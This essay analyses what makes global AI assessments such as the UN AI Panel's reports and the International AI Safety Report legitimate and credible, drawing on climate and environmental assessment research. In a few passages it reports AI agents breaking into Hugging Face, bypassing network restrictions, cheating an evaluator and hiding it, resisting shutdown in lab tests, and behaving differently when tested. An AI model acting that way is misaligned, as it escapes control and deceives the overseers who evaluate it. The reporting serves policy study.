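# What makes a global AI assessment politically legitimate and scientifically credible

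## What a global AI assessment is and who produces one

A global AI assessment is a report that summarizes for all governments what researchers know about artificial intelligence. Experts write it, and an international process selects those experts or their advisers. Two such assessments exist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a body of 40 experts, released its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a series led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has appeared twice, in January 2025 and February 2026. Panels on climate change and biodiversity have done similar work for much longer. All of them need legitimacy, which means that governments regard the process as fair, and credibility, which means that scientists regard the content as sound.

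### What an assessment does

An assessment is a structured expert judgement of existing research, made to inform decisions. Its authors collect the studies on a question rather than run experiments of their own. They judge how reliable each study is and state what the evidence supports, where it conflicts and what is still unknown.

The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report*, for example, compared two findings on jobs. Employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The Panel took the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Later in the report, it listed labour-market effects among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

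Each of the two studies behind that passage is a research paper, in which economists gathered data and reported what they found in one country. A literature review would describe both papers, and any scholar can write one, usually for other scholars. An economist who told a minister that young workers were in trouble would be giving an expert opinion, which is quick and perhaps correct but rests on one person's authority. A law requiring employers to retrain those workers would be regulation. An assessment is requested by governments and written by a group with varied expertise, which judges the evidence, answers for that judgement, and stops there. The judgement is the part most open to challenge. Neither study was designed to compare the two countries, so differences in method or in the workers studied might explain some of the gap that the Panel attributed to institutions.

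The usual phrase for informing policy without recommending it is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Member states wrote a version of it into the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN Panel. Under this rule, authors address questions that governments face and may set out the options and their likely effects. They leave the choice to governments because it involves trading off costs, rights and interests, and scientists have no special authority to make those trade-offs.

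The UN Panel's first thematic brief, a short report on a single subject, follows the rule. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, covers an incident in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents. The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous technology, and presents these approaches as possible options without recommending any of them.

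The line between findings and recommendations is not always clear. On languages and cultures that AI systems serve badly, the *Preliminary Report* contains the sentence "Proactive investment is needed", which a strict reader would call a recommendation. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the machines, and that trying to be neutral in this way is itself political. The objection applies more to the definition than to the whole report. Salvaggio quotes a passage in which the Panel traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, and elsewhere the Panel points out that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards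 and release. But a government that copies the definition into a law will not include the rest of the report.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN Panel goes back to 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres convened a group of technologists and academics after ChatGPT's release (Lennon, *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*, UN News). The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and an accompanying global forum. Member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly set up the two bodies on 26 August 2025, without a vote.

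Under that resolution, the 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. They must produce one report a year and may add thematic briefs. Military uses of AI are outside their remit. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, by a recorded vote of 117 to two according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, according to the UN Panel's *FAQ*. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

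The *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, after about three months of work. It covers seven domains, from the science of AI through health, education and the economy to security, human rights and child safety. In a press release that day, the UN Panel called it "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The first Safety Report had come out almost eighteen months earlier, so the claim to be first should be read narrowly. The *Preliminary Report* was new in having a mandate from the whole UN membership and a remit that gave opportunities the same weight as risks.

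Member states created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the Panel. It is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society, and it has no power to regulate. The Panel must present its annual report there. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the *Preliminary Report* appeared. The second will take place in New York in May 2027 and will be informed by the Panel's next annual report, its first full one, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

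The second meeting will matter more than the first. Its co-chairs are to hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about the priorities of AI governance, and the results will go into a UN review of the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly plans for its session beginning in 2027. The Assembly may also decide in that review whether the Panel continues. The Panel describes itself as a standing mechanism, but governments could decide its future after seeing only one preliminary report, one full report and a few briefs.

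The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, dated 21 September 2026, was its newest publication as of early December. The Panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" and intends to post updates. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Panel stressed that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The UN does, however, provide the secretariat, which handles logistics and gives substantive support when the Panel asks for it.

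### The Safety Report

The Safety Report began outside the UN. In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the governments that attended asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and its dangers. Bengio became chair, and he has ultimate responsibility for the current edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A team of over 30 people wrote it, with full discretion over the content.

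Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its members, including China, India, Kenya, the European Union and the UN; the United States is not on the report's list. Panel members, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups comment on a draft, and the writers take up the comments "where appropriate". Panel members give only technical feedback, and neither they nor the writers endorse any policy. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

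The second edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI systems can do, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered, partly so that their work would complement the UN Panel's. The two still overlap, because the UN Panel writes about cyberattacks and loss of control as well as the dropped subjects.

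The two assessments share people as well as subjects. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and two other members of the Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The *Preliminary Report* also cites the Safety Report for several of its main points. One is the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may have missed their chance by the time it arrives. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

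### The climate and biodiversity panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual standard of comparison. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and its 195 member governments commission the reports. Scientists, most of them unpaid, write the reports over cycles of five to seven years. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on the wording. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which was created in 2012 and has about 150 member governments, follows much the same procedure.

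Neither AI assessment gives governments comparable control over the text. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He calls the balance a "fragile equilibrium". In his account, climate and biodiversity show that collective action can follow when an institution finds this balance, and an institution that loses it also loses its authority.

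### Why AI is hard to assess

Climate scientists can spend six years on a report because the physics of the greenhouse effect will not change in that time, but AI systems will. According to the *Preliminary Report*, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cited research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. By November 2026 the evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the Panel's range was out of date within five months of publication.

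Events can make a report out of date as quickly as new scores can. The *Preliminary Report* describes AI systems that violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. Between May and July 2026, while the Panel was finishing and releasing that report, OpenAI's agents were bypassing network restrictions, cheating an evaluator and trying to hide it. The Panel could not address this until the September brief.

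Companies also own much of the evidence. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the temperature of the atmosphere, but private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 and know things about them that outsiders do not. The UN Panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Even with better access, test results could be unreliable, because a model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that this second problem had become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident relied on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation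 by METR and wider research.

AI expertise is as concentrated as the AI industry. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Most governments, including those of many rich countries, lack staff who could examine the most capable models themselves. The UN Panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Research on AI's effects is also skewed towards rich countries, large firms and English. The General Assembly appointed Panel members from every region, but most of the studies they read still describe a small part of the world.

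Experts also disagree about the gravest risks. The first Safety Report, published in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition span much of that range. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will unfold over decades, as those of electricity did.

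Part of the disagreement is about how AI will develop, which data can only partly predict. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically. Researchers who expect a plateau and those who expect acceleration can agree on every fact about the Hugging Face incident and still disagree about how worrying it is. In its brief, the UN Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

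## What legitimacy and credibility require, and where they conflict

The best-known research on why governments use some scientific assessments and ignore others comes from environmental policy. In the 1990s and 2000s, a research programme linked to Harvard compared assessments of climate change, acid rain, biodiversity and water. According to Clark, Mitchell and Cash in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the researchers first expected the content of the reports and the ties between authors and users to explain most of the difference in influence, but changed their minds after a first round of case studies. An assessment needed good science to be influential, but users also had to find it relevant to their decisions and fairly produced.

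### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues gave these conditions the names scholars still use. Salience is relevance to the choices a user faces. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility is the user's belief that the information meets scientific and technical standards. Legitimacy is the user's belief that the process was unbiased and considered the values, interests and circumstances of different people.

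All three are judgements people make about an assessment, so the same report can pass with one audience and fail with another. Cash and colleagues imagine a state geological survey that assesses an underground water supply. State officials trust the result because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and other scientists have reviewed the work. Landowners distrust it because the geologists do not know the conditions on their land. Most users cannot check the science themselves, so they look at who took part, which organisation ran the work and whether interests seem to have decided the result. They are also more likely to trust an assessment that others already trust. Most governments will have to judge AI assessments this way.

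The framework's main claim is that an assessment has to reach a minimum level of all three qualities with several audiences at once, and that high levels of two do not make up for a lack of the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience. Its intended readers, the governments in the UN biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy because participants from developing countries objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Cash and colleagues do not say how high the thresholds are, and think they vary by issue and over time. Clark and colleagues add that passing all three appeared necessary but not sufficient for influence.

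### The northern cod

In one of the programme's cases, a complaint about fairness was also a complaint about the science. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, coastal states took control of fishing up to 200 miles from their shores. Many people expected a new generation of fisheries scientists to make fishing sustainable by estimating the size of a stock and calculating how many fish the fleet could take without shrinking the stock.

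Scientists assessing the cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador used the offshore fleet's catch rates in their calculations. These rates can stay high while a stock shrinks, because a well-equipped fleet goes wherever the remaining fish gather. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer cod and disputed the offshore fleet's claim that the stock was healthy, but the scientists had no comparable way to include the inshore fishermen's observations. The inshore fishermen also distrusted the scientific advisory committee because of its close ties to Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans, which they considered politicised.

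The cod stock then collapsed. The department later set up a more transparent assessment process open to more groups, and preliminary interviews suggested that people found the resulting assessments fairer and more believable.

Cash and colleagues read the inshore fishermen's complaint as mainly about legitimacy, since the fishermen objected that the assessment considered only the offshore fleet's observations. But the observations it left out were also evidence of the decline, so a fairer process would have given the scientists better data. It might not have saved the cod, because officials would still have had to cut catches against the offshore industry's wishes.

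### When one aim helps or harms another

Wider participation has improved the science in other cases too. A centre that forecasts the effects of El Niño for Pacific islands asked local water managers, farmers and emergency officials what they needed to know, and used their rainfall and river data in its models. Its forecasts became specific to each island, and users came to see them as believable and fair.

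Participation can also weaken credibility. Conventional plant breeders kept farmers out of their trials for fear that uneven growing conditions would spoil the experiments. Their research stayed credible among scientists, but the new crops often lacked the taste or storage qualities that farmers wanted, and farmers had no reason to regard the process as theirs. An AI panel that asks ministers which questions matter to them will probably write a more relevant report, but critics may say that politicians steered it. Keeping ministers out avoids that charge, but the panel may then answer questions that no government is asking. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2014) identifies four potential trade-offs of this general kind in bodies that link biodiversity science to policy. For global assessments, the sharpest conflict is over whether governments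 should approve the text.

A water-management case in Nebraska suggests that an assessment's legitimacy and credibility depend heavily on what outsiders are allowed to do. Farmers and state officials chose the questions for a model of the local aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do to water levels. Technicians from the local water district supplied measurements from wells. The scientists kept control of their research and had other scientists review it. A district manager and a county agricultural adviser mediated between the groups. Several water districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping but had no trusted model to help them persuade local people. The comparison is informal, and the places may have differed in other ways. Still, the Nebraskan arrangement offers a workable rule for an AI panel, which could let governments help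 choose the questions and submit evidence while the experts decide what the evidence shows.

### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

Everything so far concerns perceived legitimacy, which means that audiences accept a process. Deserved legitimacy means that they have good reason to accept it. Political scientists often study perceived legitimacy because they can measure it. The chapter *Theory of elite influence and popular legitimacy*, for example, examines how information from elites changes citizens' beliefs about international organisations. If a president calls a panel corrupt, its perceived legitimacy may fall even if its rules stay the same.

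The opposite problem arises when a panel behaves well but outsiders cannot tell. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make roughly this complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The Panel named its donors, they write, but did not explain how it manages donors' influence or its members' own interests. They say this is not evidence of capture. In their view, the Panel is asking the public to trust its members because they are scientists, whereas climate scientists had to earn trust through transparency. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so this is not criticism from an opponent of the idea. It implies that deserved legitimacy requires both a fair process and enough published information for others to recognise it as fair.

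Two hypothetical panels show how legitimacy and credibility can diverge. Suppose first that twenty leading researchers, all at American, British and Canadian universities, assess AI's effects on work around the world. They have no ties to companies, they publish their methods, and outside experts review their draft. They know the American payroll data well but have read almost nothing about call centres in Manila or Nairobi, so they base their global conclusions on evidence from a few rich countries. Many scientists would call the report sound. Even if every sentence in it were true, the governments of Kenya and the Philippines would have good reason to object to the process, because nobody asked them what mattered. They might also be right about the science, as the inshore fishermen were. The researchers' nationalities would matter much less on a narrower question, such as whether a model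 can detect that it is being tested.

The IPCC shares some of this panel's weakness. In several recent IPCC reports, 42% of authors came from Europe and 19% from North America and the Caribbean (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Africa, Asia and Latin America together supplied less than a third, though more than three-quarters of the world's people live there. Governments still use the reports, probably in part because they also participate by commissioning them and approving the summaries.

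Suppose a panel has forty members, drawn from every region, and each member can veto any finding. Nine of the ten best studies show that automated hiring tools reject older applicants more often than younger ones with the same qualifications. Members from countries that export the tools object, so the panel writes that "effects vary by context". Every government accepts the report, so its perceived legitimacy is high. Its deserved legitimacy is lower, because the process gave exporters' interests more weight than those of older applicants. The report is also less credible, because readers cannot tell whether the vague wording reflects weak studies or a bargain among members.

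A defender of this panel could reply that a statement signed by forty people with opposed interests is hard to dismiss, however cautious it is. That is an advantage if the panel says that its statement includes only what every member accepts, and publishes the disputed findings alongside it. Without those steps, the caution misleads readers. The veto causes this problem, and a panel could drop it while keeping its broad membership.

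### Oweke's criteria for the UN Panel

In a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke asked what the UN Panel would need to be both legitimate and credible. His first premise is that governments grant legitimacy to institutions they see as responsive to their priorities, representative of different national contexts and attentive to the politics around a decision. His second is that credibility requires rigorous methods, independence from political influence and the freedom to present evidence that governments find uncomfortable. His third is that too much government involvement damages credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make the findings irrelevant to them.

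Oweke then compares the UN Panel with the climate and biodiversity panels, which manage the tension through detailed rules and layered structures that separate the roles of governments and experts. These procedures mean that their reports take years. The UN Panel must report annually, and its founding resolution did not set out its working methods. Oweke concludes that its legitimacy will depend on transparent decisions about procedure, demonstrable independence and diverse perspectives in its reports. Its credibility will depend on rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts, and on findings that keep pace with AI.

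The conclusion doesn't fully follow from the first premise, because it replaces responsiveness to governments' priorities with independence. Some governments may not accept that change. Oweke reports that developing countries had argued for a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, while countries in the global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. A government that wanted such a link could agree that the Panel meets all six criteria and still feel ignored. The first premise is about being seen as legitimate, whereas transparency and demonstrable independence are mainly ways to deserve to be seen that way.

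The six criteria also do not divide neatly between the two aims.

| Criterion | Effect on legitimacy | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent procedure | Governments can check whether the rules treated them fairly | Scientists can check how the authors reached a finding |
| Demonstrable independence | Reassures those who fear control by companies or rival states, but may put off governments that wanted a say | Removes a reason to suspect the findings |
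| Diverse perspectives | Gives more countries and groups a part in the work | Helps if new members bring missing evidence, and harms if they lack expertise |
| Rigorous selection of evidence | Depends on whether the rules leave out some regions or groups | Guards against picking convenient studies |
| Review of drafts | Gives governments and affected groups a hearing | Catches errors and unsupported claims |
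| Keeping pace with AI | Does little for fairness, and short deadlines favour governments with large staffs | Prevents outdated claims, but leaves less time for review |

Transparent procedure and review of drafts serve both legitimacy and credibility with the least conflict, as long as reviewers can comment but cannot dictate changes. Keeping pace with AI serves only credibility, and it arguably belongs under salience, which Oweke does not treat as a separate aim. The other requirements can serve both aims or bring them into conflict, depending on how they are designed. This is least obvious for evidence rules. A rule that admitted only peer-reviewed studies would look rigorous, but it could exclude much of what people know about AI in countries where few researchers publish.

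### Criticism of the framework

Oweke treats independence as a condition of both credibility and legitimacy. The overlap goes back to the original definitions. Cash and colleagues define legitimacy partly as freedom from bias, but they also say that people judge credibility by whether "interests" or "science" decided the result. A survey that asked diplomats whether the UN Panel was unbiased would therefore measure some credibility and some legitimacy.

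Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, object that the three concepts are hazy and have various meanings, which makes them hard to measure and to use in a systematic evaluation. (They write "relevance" for salience.) The thresholds add to the problem. When governments ignore an assessment, an analyst can always say that it fell below the threshold for one of the three qualities, and unless each threshold is measured separately, no failure could count against the theory. The terms work better as a list of questions to ask about a panel than as a way to predict which panel will succeed.

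Another objection is that the list reflects what scientists care about. Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, drew on more than seventy interviews with policymakers and on experience in urban water management to propose four other criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. None of these obviously corresponds to legitimacy. That may reflect water management more than policymakers in general, since an official who runs a city's water supply has less reason than a UN delegate to worry that a rival country shaped the evidence. Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015), in *Adding ‘iterativity’ to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, kept the original three criteria and added iterativity to capture how the relationship between science and policy changes over time. This fourth criterion suits a panel that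 reports every year and can correct its procedures between reports.

Cash returned to the framework almost two decades later in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020). He and Belloy considered four newer pressures on it: the links between local and global problems, demands for equity, digital technology and "post-truth" politics. They tentatively concluded that the framework remained useful and offered hypotheses for others to test, including that special attention to salience and legitimacy would make equitable outcomes more likely.

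The journal published the peer reviews, and one reviewer wrote that the draft could be read as "an uncritical reconfirmation of an existing framework". Cash and Belloy acknowledged some critiques and added material on institutional barriers to the use of knowledge. Their revision applied the framework to a wider range of problems but did not say how to measure a threshold. The same reviewer doubted that an open process and well-explained science are enough to make people accept findings, because people's values affect how they take in scientific information. If the reviewer is right, the transparency that Oweke recommends will increase deserved legitimacy more than perceived legitimacy.

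### Evidence that process affects influence

The evidence that a fair process makes assessments more influential is suggestive, and none of it concerns AI. The Harvard-linked programme produced the largest body of case studies, but Clark and colleagues say they meant to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses. Some of their cases point to causes outside the process. Stacy VanDeveer, for example, found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the region's politics had changed, and less because the assessments had.

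*Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts, 2016) compared 15 cases in which researchers had advised on environmental planning, using surveys of decision-makers and expert reviews of each case. Legitimacy was associated with policy impact more often than credibility or salience was. The University of Vermont, where Ricketts is a professor, called the study the first quantitative analysis of its kind. The university also reported that policymakers were more likely to see research as unbiased when the researchers had met landowners, conservation groups or businesses.

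Fifteen cases are too few to separate several possible causes with much confidence. All came from one organisation, the Natural Capital Project, and used the same scientific tool, so credibility may have varied too little to show an effect. Officials who had acted on the research may also have remembered the process as fairer than it seemed at the time.

An experiment with farmers in Zimbabwe has a stronger design. The government issued seasonal rainfall forecasts, but many farmers in southern Africa did not receive such forecasts in time or did not know how to interpret them. *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) compared farmers who had attended a short workshop with farmers who had heard the forecasts in other ways. Janet Raloff reported in *Science News* that the researchers chose the workshop farmers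 at random in several villages. The workshops, held before planting, covered the forecasts, why they were uncertain and how farmers could respond to them. Workshop farmers were significantly more likely to use the forecasts. Farmers who said they had used them also had significantly better harvests than their past record would suggest.

Because selection was random, the workshops probably caused the greater use of forecasts. The harvest result is weaker evidence, because the farmers chose whether to use a forecast, and those who did may have been better farmers anyway. A later account published by Tudor Rose describes the project as a test of ways to overcome obstacles to using forecasts, including doubts about their legitimacy. But farmers left the workshops better informed and more involved, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from a sense of fairness.

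Researchers can't randomly assign ministers to a fair or an unfair UN process, so they will have to study global assessments by comparing cases. The two AI assessments are unusually similar because they overlap in leadership and subjects, but the UN General Assembly appointed only the UN Panel's members. If governments that had no part in the Safety Report cite the Panel on the shared subjects and ignore the Safety Report, the appointment process would be a plausible explanation. The Panel's annual slot at the Global Dialogue would be another, and a researcher would have to separate the effects of the two.

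## Who sets the rules and the scope, and what is published about them

Every assessment needs rules for choosing authors, reviewing drafts and settling disagreements, and someone must decide which subjects it covers. A government that dislikes a finding can attack these decisions without disputing the science. Governments jointly adopt the rules for the climate and biodiversity panels. The Safety Report's chair makes the final decision on nearly everything. The UN Panel's experts can write most of their own rules, but they do not appear to have published any.

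### Three ways of making the rules

Member governments run the IPCC and IPBES through a plenary, a meeting at which every member has a seat. The plenary adopts the rules of procedure and agrees what each report will cover before the authors start writing. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how IPBES member states take part in a scoping stage that settles the objectives, scope and outline. A government that took part will find it hard to complain later that the report ignored its concerns, but it also has an early chance to keep an awkward subject out.

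One government, the UK's, wrote the Safety Report's rules. Its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out principles and procedures in 33 short paragraphs. The chair has final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice for each report. The chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. A member who still disagrees with the near-final text can ask for the objection to be noted in a footnote or appendix. Ireland's representative dissented this way from the interim report of May 2024, out of concern that its general tone was "excessively negative".

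The British government set the report's procedures unilaterally and gave the chair full editorial control, which Pouget and colleagues list among the report's limitations. This arrangement does have advantages over a plenary. Readers know who is responsible for every sentence, and the interim report came out about six months after the Bletchley summit.

The 2024 procedures applied only to the two versions of the first report and called for a review before any later edition. No revised version of the procedures appears to be public. While the second edition was in preparation, the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still referred to "a set of principles and procedures" for the advisory panel. The second edition kept the central feature, Bengio's ultimate responsibility for the report. But its readers cannot be sure which of the other rules still applied, even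 though the series' own principles call for a process that is "open and publicly known".

### What the General Assembly fixed and what it left open

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the UN Panel. Governments had a first draft by 19 March 2025, and outside researchers, including the Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative (2025), published recommendations on the mandate and working methods during the talks. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 that August, specifying the Panel's make-up and outputs precisely but leaving most of its working methods open.

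| Matter | What the resolution fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One summary report a year, based on existing research, plus any thematic briefs the Panel thinks necessary | Who picks the subjects, and by what criteria |
| Leadership | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs | What powers they have |
| Outside experts | The Panel may consult them informally | How it chooses them and whether it names them |
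| Decisions | Nothing | Whether members vote, and what counts as consensus |
| Drafts | Members must take part in drafting and reviewing | Whether anyone outside the Panel reviews the text |
| Contact with governments | Up to two sessions a year in which the co-chairs update the Assembly and hear views | What the Panel does with those views |
| Openness | Donors' contributions must be public | Minutes, submissions and reasons for choosing topics |

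The resolution does not even require the Panel to write rules. By contrast, the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), an implementing regulation, requires the scientific panel created under the EU's AI Act to adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, include rules on voting, and review the rules at least every two years. The EU panel also needs its secretariat's agreement to adopt them, a condition that would be hard to reconcile with the UN Panel's independence. But the General Assembly could have required written rules without giving anyone a veto over them.

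The Assembly's restraint can be defended. If governments had negotiated the procedures in detail, their dispute over a channel for government influence would probably have spread to voting, review and the choice of evidence. Leaving these matters to the experts kept governments out of the science, but it also meant that 40 people from different fields had to work out a procedure and write a report in about three months.

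The UN Panel does not seem to have published its procedure, if it has written one down. When the *Preliminary Report* came out, the menu on the Panel's website offered members, a timeline, resources and an FAQ, but no rules. The *FAQ*'s answer on how outsiders can take part mostly repeats the resolution: the Panel will form working groups and may consult experts informally.

The fullest account of the UN Panel's methods is a short passage at the back of the *Preliminary Report*. The Panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its members reached "broad consensus", and none had to endorse every point, but the Panel did not explain how broad a consensus had to be. It said that three editing and drafting staff answered to the Panel on content. It also listed nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments but did not describe what they did.

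Suppose 25 members want to include a finding and 15 object. If the Panel has already agreed that a finding needs the support of three-quarters of its members, the finding is left out under a rule that the 25 had accepted. If there is no rule, somebody has to decide during the dispute whether 25 is enough, and the losing side may suspect that the decision depended on what the finding said. Rules protect a panel from this suspicion only if it adopts them before the dispute, and it has to publish them for outsiders to check that it did.

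### How scope shapes an assessment

Scope determines which studies the authors read, which expertise they need and which governments' concerns the report addresses. No panel can cover everything. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University noted that one database of AI risks had grown to 1,600 entries.

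Fournier-Tombs was more concerned with whether the assessment should be global or national than with which subjects it should cover. The IPCC assesses global risks. The system for monitoring food insecurity assesses vulnerable countries one at a time, and a high enough score can trigger help. The World Health Organization relies on countries to assess their own epidemic risks and report back. Fournier-Tombs expected the UN Panel to start at the global level and suggested adding national assessments later, because a country that uses little AI faces different risks from one that uses a lot. At either level, the measures should stay comparable from year to year so that governments can tell whether their policies are working. The *Preliminary Report* is mostly global and uses national findings, such as those on American and Danish workers, mainly to illustrate general points.

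The choice of subjects is also political. Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI to frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, including many low-income countries, China and France. A broad report takes longer and gives governments more to argue about, and Britain or the United States might fear that it dilutes the discussion of risk. Governments have not settled their wider differences either. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue wrote in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

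The General Assembly set only broad limits on the UN Panel's scope, which covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It gave the Dialogue seven themes, from safe and trustworthy systems to open-source software, but gave the Panel none. The Panel's *FAQ* offers several of these themes as examples of what the Panel might study, but the experts can choose others.

### The exclusion of military AI

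The military exclusion became stricter during the negotiations. In the UN General Assembly's draft of June 2025, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement that had promised a panel. By the draft of 17 July, negotiators had extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The final resolution keeps this wording in its preamble, where UN resolutions usually give background, but the Panel treats it as a firm limit on its work.

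The UN Panel therefore left autonomous weapons out of the *Preliminary Report*, along with chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". It did cover the risk that terrorists or other private groups might use AI to make such weapons, and listed it among the subjects where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions.

Military and non-military uses of other technologies are harder to separate. The report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found long-hidden flaws in operating systems and web browsers. A bank's security team, a criminal gang and a military cyber unit could all use that ability, but only the bank and the gang are clearly within the Panel's remit.

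Excluding military AI probably made it easier for governments to create the Panel without a vote. It also spares the experts from judging a subject on which much of the evidence is secret. But a government reading the report for a full picture of AI's dangers will find nothing on some of the gravest. The Panel devoted a section of the report to the exclusion and quoted the resolution, so readers know about this gap and the reason for it.

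### A broad report beside a narrow one

The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Pouget and colleagues point out that this leaves out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects on societies. They still wanted a report of this kind to continue. Their paper grew out of a workshop in July 2024, when governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact. They argue that no single assessment can be fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to every government at once.

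The paper therefore proposes two assessments. The UN would publish a broad report on benefits and risks every few years, with governments involved as deeply as they are in the IPCC. Another body would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control its text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The paper considers the OECD (an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries), the network of national AI safety institutes and the International Science Council as possible hosts. The two processes could share advisers or sign a formal agreement, but neither should have to wait for the other. Otherwise, a dispute at the UN could delay the report on advanced AI.

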